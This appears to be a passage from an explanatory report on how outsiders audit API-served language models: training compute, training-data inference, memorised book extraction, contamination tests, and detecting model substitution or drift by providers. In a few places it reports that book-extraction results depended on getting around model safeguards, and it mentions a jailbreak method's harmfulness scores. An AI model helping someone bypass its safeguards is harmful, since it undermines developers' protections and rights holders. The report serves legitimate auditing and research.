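The figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In a separate estimate of the model's cost, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30% utilization, the low figures give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, already above the estimate in the table. At 50%, the high figures give 7 × 10²⁶. The two results differ by a factor of almost 8 because the differences in the number of chips (2.5 times), training days (1.8 times) and utilization (1.7 times) multiply. Epoch AI considered its evidence about the cluster better than its evidence about compute, and it later expected GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

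Estimates for 2026 models are scarce. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have probably exceeded Grok 4's compute, though outsiders cannot show it. An Epoch AI table of 2026 models has no compute figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash and marks the model "Unverified". Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, looked for reliable compute estimates for recent models and found none.

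An outsider could still try to calculate training compute from a guessed size. The Memo suggests 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. If 3% of the parameters are active, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the formula 6*ND* gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. If 28% are active, as in Mixtral 8x7B, it gives 8.4 × 10²⁶, more than eight times the threshold. Replacing 5 trillion with Li's 1.6 trillion cuts both results by about two thirds, so the estimates range from 2.9 × 10²⁵ to 8.4 × 10²⁶ even with the number of tokens fixed at 100 trillion.

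## Finding out what a model was trained on

Developers name few sources in the summaries of training data that European and Californian law requires. Researchers have found ways to infer the data's mix of languages, the date of its newest material and whether it includes particular texts. Some of these methods need only a file that the developer has published, while others need log-probabilities, which the APIs of the strongest models no longer return.

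### The mix of languages and code

A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens. Developers often publish it even for a closed model, so that customers can work out what a request will cost. Nearly all of them build it with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single bytes (roughly, characters), counts every pair of neighbors in a sample of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It repeats these counts and merges tens of thousands of times. The published file lists the merges in order, so each entry shows which pair was most frequent at that step.

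Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used this order to work out what the sample contained. Suppose a developer mixed English text and Python code in unknown proportions. A researcher counts pairs in separate samples of each:

| Pair | Count per 1,000 characters of English | Count per 1,000 characters of Python |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| s + e | 10 | 25 |
| th + e, after the first merge | 18 | 3 |

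If Python makes up a share α of the mixture, "t + h" occurs 30 − 25α times per 1,000 characters and "s + e" occurs 10 + 15α times. If the merge list begins with "t + h", α is at most 50%. If "s + e" comes second, ahead of "th + e", which occurs 18 − 15α times, then 10 + 15α must be at least 18 − 15α, so α is at least about 27%. Thousands of later merges narrow the range. Hayase and colleagues solved for 116 categories at once. Their samples never matched a developer's data exactly, so they looked for the proportions that violated these inequalities as little as possible.

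They first tried the method on tokenizers they had built. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. With five kinds of source, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because English books and English web pages share most of their vocabulary. For tokenizers built from general web text in ten languages, the error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when the team counted pairs in samples from Wikipedia articles.

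The method estimated that the data for OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer was 99.1% English. For the GPT-3.5 tokenizer, which GPT-4 also uses, it estimated 62.6% code and 3.2% non-English text. The non-English share rose to 39.0% for GPT-4o, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1% of the data. This fits OpenAI's description of GPT-4o as more multilingual.

These figures apply to the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. For the first LLaMA models, Hayase and colleagues inferred that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's data, but Meta had reported 4.5% for the models' data. Meta later built the Llama 3 tokenizer by adding merges to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 list, so most of Llama 3's list reflects OpenAI's choices. The method needs no API access and can show that a whole language was missing. For LLaMA, it estimated 0.0% each for Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. It can't detect a single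 book, and it doesn't work if the developer keeps the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

### Knowledge cutoffs

Developers often state a knowledge cutoff, but a model may know little about the months or even years before it. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues define the effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version the model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and looked for the month whose versions gave the model the lowest perplexity. The training data for the open RedPajama model included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the model best matched the articles as they stood in mid-2019.

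RedPajama's training data is public, so the team could find out why. New web crawls pick up many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software missed copies with small differences and even some exact ones. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023.

Without log-probabilities, researchers can ask a model about dated events. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have reliably answered in advance. Another model graded the answers, and an algorithm searched for dates when the average score dropped.

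| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops, like the one for Claude Sonnet 4, may mark separate phases of training. But at least eleven models from nine companies had a drop dated between 19 and 26 February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point, and the cause is more probably the questions or something common to everyone's web data. Refusals also distort the results. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about events between its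 two drops and may have known some of the answers.

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) put more effort into measuring error. They use 200 multiple-choice finance questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and look for a decline in accuracy from a high level to a low one. Their statistical test limits the chance of detecting a nonexistent decline to 5% per model. They also repeat the calculation on 1,000 resampled sets of questions to see how much the estimated date varies.

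Both tests need only text replies. If a model reliably answers questions about events in a given month that it could not have predicted, its training data must include something written then or later. Wrong answers don't show that the data ends earlier, because the developer may have added a small amount of newer text in post-training. *Re-Search* (2026) cites two dates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's summary gives about May 2025 as the latest date for some of the data, while an outside audit put the effective cutoff at July 2025. The audit may be two months off, or DeepSeek may have used some later material.

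### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in the training data. The usual test statistic is the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training on a text lowers its loss, but a contract full of standard clauses may have a low loss even if the model never saw it, and an unusual poem may have a high one even if it did. Some tests correct for this by subtracting a second model's loss on the same text. With either statistic, the researcher needs comparable texts that the model definitely hasn't seen, and can then set a threshold that, say, only 5% of them pass.

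Such texts are hard to find, so researchers often treat texts from before a model's cutoff as seen and later ones as unseen. The two groups mention different people, events and years, so a test may succeed just by telling old text from new. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six published data sets with a classifier that uses only the words in a text, not the model's output. They found strong differences between the supposedly seen and unseen texts in all the sets that researchers had assembled after the fact. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that classifiers of this kind did better than the membership tests. The tests' reported successes are therefore weak evidence that they detect training data.

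When developers have removed duplicates from the training data, many tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text do little better than chance. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two possible reasons. First, developers often train on a huge dataset only once, so a single text may have little effect on the model. Second, texts outside the training data share many phrases with texts in it.

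A weak test is little help in deciding whether a model was trained on a particular text. Suppose the model was trained on half of a group of 1,000 texts, and the test flags 10% of that half and 5% of the other. It flags 50 texts correctly and 25 wrongly, so a third of its flags are wrong. Of the 925 texts it doesn't flag, 49% were in the training data, so a negative result barely changes the initial 50% chance. The researcher also needs log-probabilities for a text they choose, and many APIs return them only for tokens that the model generates, or not at all.

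### Tests for a benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) describes a test that does not need matched texts. Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. There is no reason to expect a model to assign the published order a higher probability than any other unless it was trained on the file, in which case it may have memorized the order along with the questions.

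In the simplest version of the test, the researcher gets the log-probability of the whole benchmark in its published order and in *m* random orders. If *k* of the random orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 99 random orders is more probable than the published order, *p* is 0.01, because the published order would come first by chance only once in 100 times. A more sensitive version splits the benchmark into groups of questions, compares each group's published order with the average of its shuffled orders, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

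Oren and colleagues checked the sensitive version by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data containing ten planted benchmarks. The test missed the three that appeared once (*p*-values from 0.16 to 0.48) and detected all seven that appeared at least 10 times (*p* below 10⁻¹⁰ for each). In a further experiment, detection became reasonably reliable at about four copies.

The researcher sets the rate of false alarms by choosing a p-value threshold. At 0.05, 31 tests on clean models would produce one or two false alarms on average. Oren and colleagues ran 31 tests on four open models and got one very low p-value, 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the science test ARC-Easy, which they treated as borderline given the number of tests. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to open models with 7 billion parameters and flagged several multilingual benchmarks at a threshold of 0.001. These results hold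 only if the order of questions in each benchmark is arbitrary. If questions about the same paragraph are adjacent, a model may assign that order a higher probability even if it wasn't trained on the benchmark.

A high p-value doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark. The test can miss a benchmark that appears only once in the training data, and it misses reworded questions and the web pages from which the benchmark's makers took their answers. It also needs the model's log-probabilities for text the user supplies, so outsiders can't run it on GPT-6 Astra.

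### Missing names in novels

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) looks for signs that a model was trained on particular books, using only the model's text replies. The researchers took 100 short passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained one character's name and no other names. They hid the name and asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to supply it. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right. Always guessing "Mary" would have been right 0.6% of the time.

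GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter novel and 57% from *1984*. It averaged 24% for novels published before 1923 and 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. *OWL* (2025) found that later models also scored high on famous books and near zero on less prominent ones.

The team could check one result directly. BERT, an older Google model, scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The team searched one of BERT's public sources, a collection supposedly made up of free books by unpublished authors, and found the novel there.

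A high score is good evidence that a model learned from text in the book, though not necessarily from a full copy. GPT-4's scores tended to be higher for books with more matching passages on the web, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. A low score doesn't show that a book was absent from the training data, because the model may have trained on it without retaining the names.

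### Long passages and whole books

A long passage reproduced word for word is the strongest evidence that a text was in the training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches may be coincidences. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models had memorized some books almost entirely.

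In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models on thirteen books in August and September 2025. They supplied only a short passage from the beginning of a book and counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words, in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Approximate cost |
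|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1 |

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 depended on getting around safeguards. The team used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a ranking of the companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, but most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the team tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs, and recovered nothing.

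Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. This result depended on getting around safeguards. The team gave the models a detailed summary of each passage and collected 100 replies. They counted a word of the book as memorized if it was part of a run of at least five words that matched any reply.

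Cooper, who co-led the study of the four commercial models, argues that this measurement is invalid. Five-word runs such as "two cups on the table" turn up by chance, and a model can rebuild short phrases from names and events in the summary. Cooper also wanted the team to run the same procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would show how many matches were false.

A breakdown in the revised paper supports much of this criticism. Average coverage in the larger set of tests was 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in runs of 50 words or more, so such runs made up less than 3% of a typical book. Liu and colleagues also added controls that compare books with replies about unrelated books, which help rule out chance matches but not phrases rebuilt from the summaries. The evidence is still strong for some titles. For GPT-4o, runs of 50 words or more covered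 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

Neither study can show that a book was absent from the training data. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but it may have memorized more. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both before and after the training that makes it follow instructions. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier version reproduced books readily and the later one hardly did, yet they could still recover most of the memorized text from the later one.

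### Use in copyright cases

Memorized text matters in court because a copy in a model or its output may infringe copyright. In 2023 OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". The extraction results make that hard to defend as a general statement, although *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats the legal meaning of memorization as a separate question.

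Ahmed and colleagues summarize three rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, American judges found that training on books can, within limits, be fair use, an exception to copyright. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that both the text a model has memorized and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when the study came out in January 2026.

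Later plaintiffs therefore have a reason to look for such evidence. Cooper reports that several current or prospective plaintiffs asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, and warns them against relying on its main figures. American courts also consider whether a copy could replace the original in the market. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost at least $11,500 and notes that they produced scattered fragments, which nobody would buy instead of the book. Ahmed and colleagues' results are more relevant here because the researchers recovered most of a novel, in order, from Gemini 2.5 Pro for about $2.

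Even when a model has memorized a complete book, outsiders can't tell from the text how the developer obtained it. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 test books in Books3 or LibGen, two pirate collections. About 90% of the matching passages longer than 150 words were missing from two large collections of web text, which suggests the developers trained on whole books, not just quotations. But a purchased copy contains the same words as a pirated one, and Anthropic has bought and scanned millions of printed books to train Claude.

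## Checking which model answers and whether it has changed

Research through an API describes whatever model is behind the endpoint, which may not be the one named in the request. A user who requests Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-5 can't see which model produced the response. If a researcher publishes results under the wrong model's name, others won't know which model to use to reproduce them.

An API's replies may differ from those of the named model for several reasons. The provider may substitute a cheaper model and charge for the advertised one. It may compress the right model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which halves the memory the parameters take up and slightly alters the model's output probabilities. It may route requests among several models or versions, perhaps according to how busy each one is. The developer may also update the model without changing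 its name. Even if the model is the advertised one, a hidden system prompt or a different temperature can change what it writes.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a two-sample test, a standard way to decide whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model (the reference) and collects several replies from each. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then

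$$D = S_{\text{ref}} + S_{\text{end}} - 2S_{\text{between}}$$

Here *S*<sub>ref</sub> is the average similarity between two replies from the reference, *S*<sub>end</sub> is the average between two replies from the endpoint, and *S*<sub>between</sub> is the average between one reply from each. If the same model wrote all the replies, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero.

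Suppose a prompt asks for a color and every reply is one word. The reference answers "blue" five times, while the endpoint answers "blue" once and "green" four times. All pairs of reference replies match, so *S*<sub>ref</sub> is 1. Six of the ten pairs of endpoint replies match (0.6), and five of the 25 pairs with one reply from each source match (0.2). The distance is 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2.

To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools the ten replies and divides them into two groups of five in every possible way. Of the 252 ways, 12 give a distance of at least 1.2, so the p-value is 12/252, or about 0.048. The test would flag the endpoint at a 5% threshold but not at 1%. With more replies, there are too many divisions to list, so the auditor tries a random selection of them.

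In simulations, Gao and colleagues collected ten replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts. At a 5% threshold, the test detected compression and hidden watermarks a median of 77.4% of the time across the alterations they tried. It was much worse at distinguishing a model stored in 16 bits from the same model stored in 32.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven did: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

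A flagged endpoint may still be serving the right model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were less varied. In three continuations of the same text, it gave a book the same publisher and year every time, while Meta's version varied these details. A provider could cause this by using a lower temperature than the customer requested.

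### Closed models have no independent reference

Gao and colleagues could run Llama themselves because Meta publishes the weights. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the only reference is the developer's own API, so an auditor can check a reseller against it but can't check the developer. If OpenAI had served a compressed model from the first day, the reference would be compressed too. Auditors can also save an endpoint's replies and compare them with later ones, which may reveal a change but can't show that the original model was as described.

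A developer could help customers check which model is answering by running it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Protection reduced the server's output by about 15% when it handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64. The developer could keep the weights private and publish a short code calculated from them, which customers would check against the certificate. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer would have to agree to the scheme.

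Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose putting a secret statistical mark in the summaries of a model's reasoning. This method also needs the provider's cooperation. The mark would be weak evidence of which model wrote the answer at a company like Anthropic, where a different model writes the summary.

### Unofficial resellers

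OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell API access in some countries, including China, and many researchers there buy it from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked at papers with public code from two large 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. The team searched other code for the resellers' addresses and found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

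The team tested eight models from each of three services between September and December 2025. It used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. The table gives the closest match for each endpoint, with mismatches in bold.

| Advertised model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | **GLM-4-9B** | **GLM-4-9B** | GPT-5 |
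| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini | **GPT-5** |
| GPT-4o mini | **GPT-4o** | GPT-4o mini | **Qwen2.5-7B** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | **DeepSeek Chat** | DeepSeek Reasoner | **DeepSeek Chat** |
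| DeepSeek Chat | **DeepSeek V3 (March version)** | DeepSeek Chat | **Gemma 2 9B** |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched the wrong model. The evidence is strongest where other tests agree. For example, Service A's "DeepSeek Reasoner" matched a model that doesn't reason before answering, and also scored 39 points below the official version on the mathematics test AIME 2025.

Other mismatches are weaker evidence of substitution. Two endpoints matched a more expensive model than the one advertised (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini), and a dishonest reseller would have no reason to make that substitution. The program may have confused closely related models. In a trial on six endpoints whose models the team knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions, but the trial did not include both a model and its mini version.

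Services A and E also probably weren't using GLM-4-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to answer requests for "GPT-5". Their accuracy on AIME was only 2 to 8 points below that of the official GPT-5, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, got 3% of the questions right in Zhang and colleagues' own runs. The resellers may have used a strong model outside the set LLMmap can identify, or sent different requests to different models. The team treats a match as support for a model's identity, not proof.

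A service that passes the fingerprint test can still give worse results. All three services passed it for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they scored about 37% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, compared with 83.8% through Google. The team suspects that the services turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. In a test of one method for getting around safeguards, the same model's harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety researcher using them would have underestimated the risk. Four of the 17 services have since closed, so nobody can repeat the experiments that relied on them.

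### Why some tests flag honest providers

Most tests flag an endpoint if its output differs from the reference model's, even though many honest providers add system prompts or use their own settings. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five small open models with three different system prompts: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They changed nothing else, so any flag in the 15 tests was a false alarm. Model Equality Testing raised ten, including three when the prompt was only a space. RUT, which checks how a reply ranks among replies from a local copy of the model, raised eight.

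Wang and colleagues' own method, AgentProv, raised one. It compares models by their choice of tools, not the wording of their replies. Tools are outside programs that a model can call to do things such as send an email. A prompt might ask the model to schedule a meeting and offer three equivalent calendar tools. The auditor repeats 20 such tasks 50 times each, counts how often the model picks each tool, and compares the counts with those from the reference. AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models. It found no difference between nine OpenAI models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter and their references on OpenAI's API.

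Fifteen trials on models with under 2 billion parameters are too few to give precise false-alarm rates, but the cause of the false alarms is common. Most APIs report how many tokens they processed, so an auditor can compare that number with the length of the prompt. At 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints, the count didn't match what the model's official prompt format would produce. Some of these endpoints had added hidden system prompts.

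Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, made testing even cheaper by asking models to pick a letter, number or color. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. For some models, though, the test also flagged a minor change of settings. The researchers conclude that replies alone can't show whether a discrepancy comes from another model or from something else in the service.

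### When only some requests go to another model

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by diverting only a fraction of its traffic to another model. AgentProv no longer detected GPT-5.4 mini being substituted for GPT-5.4 once the real model answered 40% of requests, so a provider could have diverted the other 60% without being detected.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs a copy of that model and calculates how improbable each reply is under the model, compared with the model's typical output. Suppose that at each of ten positions the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. Its own replies would contain one unlikely token on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. A reply with five unlikely tokens scores (5 − 1)/0.95, or about 4.2.

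A higher temperature raises the scores of all a provider's replies, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the average score is closest to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The endpoint fails if it has more of these than the model itself produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which include different repetition penalties and a default system prompt.

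Mei and colleagues tested 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint failed more than 6.9% of the time. When they took 10% of the replies from a substitute model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Calibrating Model Equality Testing and RUT to tolerate the same honest variation left them unable to detect any of the main substitutes at that rate.

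API-TAIL has limits too. In one setting, it detected the previous release of Qwen at most 7% of the time, even when that model produced a quarter of the replies. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-6 Astra.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate what share of requests a provider diverts. Their method, IRIS, asks for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. A classifier marks replies that are untypical of the advertised model. If *f* is the share of such replies from the endpoint, *a* the share from the real model and *q* the share from the substitute, the diverted share is

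$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{f-a}{q-a}$$

For example, if 5% of the real model's replies and 65% of the substitute's are untypical, and 23% of the endpoint's replies are untypical, then the provider is diverting 30% of requests to the substitute, because (0.23 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05) = 0.30.

The researchers tested IRIS by mixing real replies from 17 models to simulate dishonest providers that divert some requests to a different model. With 80 requests, IRIS detected a diversion of 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. Its estimates of the diverted share were off by about 4 percentage points. These figures cover only the 218 of 272 pairs of models that were different enough to tell apart. Many of the other 54 pairs were close relatives, such as two sizes of Qwen3, which a provider might well swap to save money. IRIS also found differences between 14 of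 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model. The researchers attributed these differences to compression and software, so IRIS can't by itself show that a provider is cheating.

A provider could also recognize unusual prompts, such as repeated requests for random digits, and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues point out that this would defeat any test with known questions. Auditors can respond by writing new prompts and keeping them private.

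### Why text tests often miss compression

Compression changes most probabilities only slightly. Suppose it raises the chance that a reply begins with "Yes" from 50% to 52%. An auditor who looked only at the first word would need nearly 10,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this at a 5% significance threshold. The log-probability would show the change in a single request, as −0.65 instead of −0.69. Longer replies help because small differences add up over many tokens, but the total can still be too small to detect.

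Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 samples from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had been right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and 80% for different sizes of the same model. Benchmarks also barely distinguished the versions. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on the knowledge test MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. Model Equality Testing detected 8-bit compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, well below the rates Gao and colleagues had reported.

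Auditors can't identify the model behind an API just by checking whether its outputs exactly match those of a local copy. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several APIs, using settings that always select the most likely token, and never got exactly the same outputs as from their own copies. Different hardware and software round numbers differently, which can change a token and therefore the rest of the reply. Rounding also affects log-probabilities, but they are still better than text for detecting whether a model has been compressed.

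Compression that leaves test scores almost unchanged matters more to a researcher studying the model's probabilities or looking for rare behavior than to a customer, who may not care about it.

### Changes over time

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose considerably. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

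Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Critics objected that the study confused a change of format or habit with a loss of ability. Correct code will fail if the model adds the marks that chat windows use to display code and someone runs the reply unedited. The result for prime numbers is also ambiguous. On a list that is half primes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a model that started doing this could score much lower without any change in mathematical skill.

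The behavior had still changed, although the objection is right about ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave different answers to the same question, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A fall of 33 points is far too large to be such noise. The change would also matter to a company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically. Chen and colleagues attributed much of the change to GPT-4 becoming worse at following instructions.

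*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a more recent case, in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The two tests led to opposite conclusions about whether the model was more often harmful or helpful in long conversations. OpenAI can put an updated version behind the same name, a problem that dated snapshots are meant to prevent.

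Repeating whole benchmarks is an expensive way to notice that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token at a time and tracks the average log-probability of each possible token. Log-probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the method uses a statistical test to separate real changes from this noise. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But the strongest models' APIs no longer return log-probabilities.

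*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the first token of each reply. It uses a low temperature and prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely. If one token's logit is 0.05 higher than the other's, at a temperature of 0.01 the model picks it over the other more than 99% of the time. An update that reverses this gap will also reverse the answer. This doesn't work on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 either, because users can't lower their temperature.

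### Anthropic's reports of degraded service

In September 2025 Anthropic admitted that faults in its systems had made Claude's replies worse for about a month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs and states that the company never reduces quality because of demand or server load. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into replies, and the third made the system choose worse outputs too often.

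Status notices quoted by Willison (2025) show that the effects were uneven. One bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and more of them from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.

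Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. The users were right that quality had declined, but no outside test seems to have measured the decline or found its cause before Anthropic did. A test's chance of detecting the problem would have depended on when it was run. An audit of 200 requests in the worst hour would have included about 32 faulty ones, but an early audit of the same size would have included only about two if the early rate was 1%.

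In 2026, outsiders had better evidence. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for about six weeks that it had gotten worse. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved*. Anthropic published an explanation later that month.

Again there were three causes, this time all changes to the product. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make replies faster, and it reversed the change on 7 April. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made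 this happen on every later turn. This made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive", according to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2026). The third change was an instruction about the length of replies.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the problems behind the complaints did not affect the API or the model's weights. If so, an auditor who compared API replies from February and April would have found no change, even though Claude Code's users had good reason to complain. Outsiders could check Anthropic's statement about the API only if someone had saved enough API replies before 4 March.

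## Designing experiments on a model behind an API

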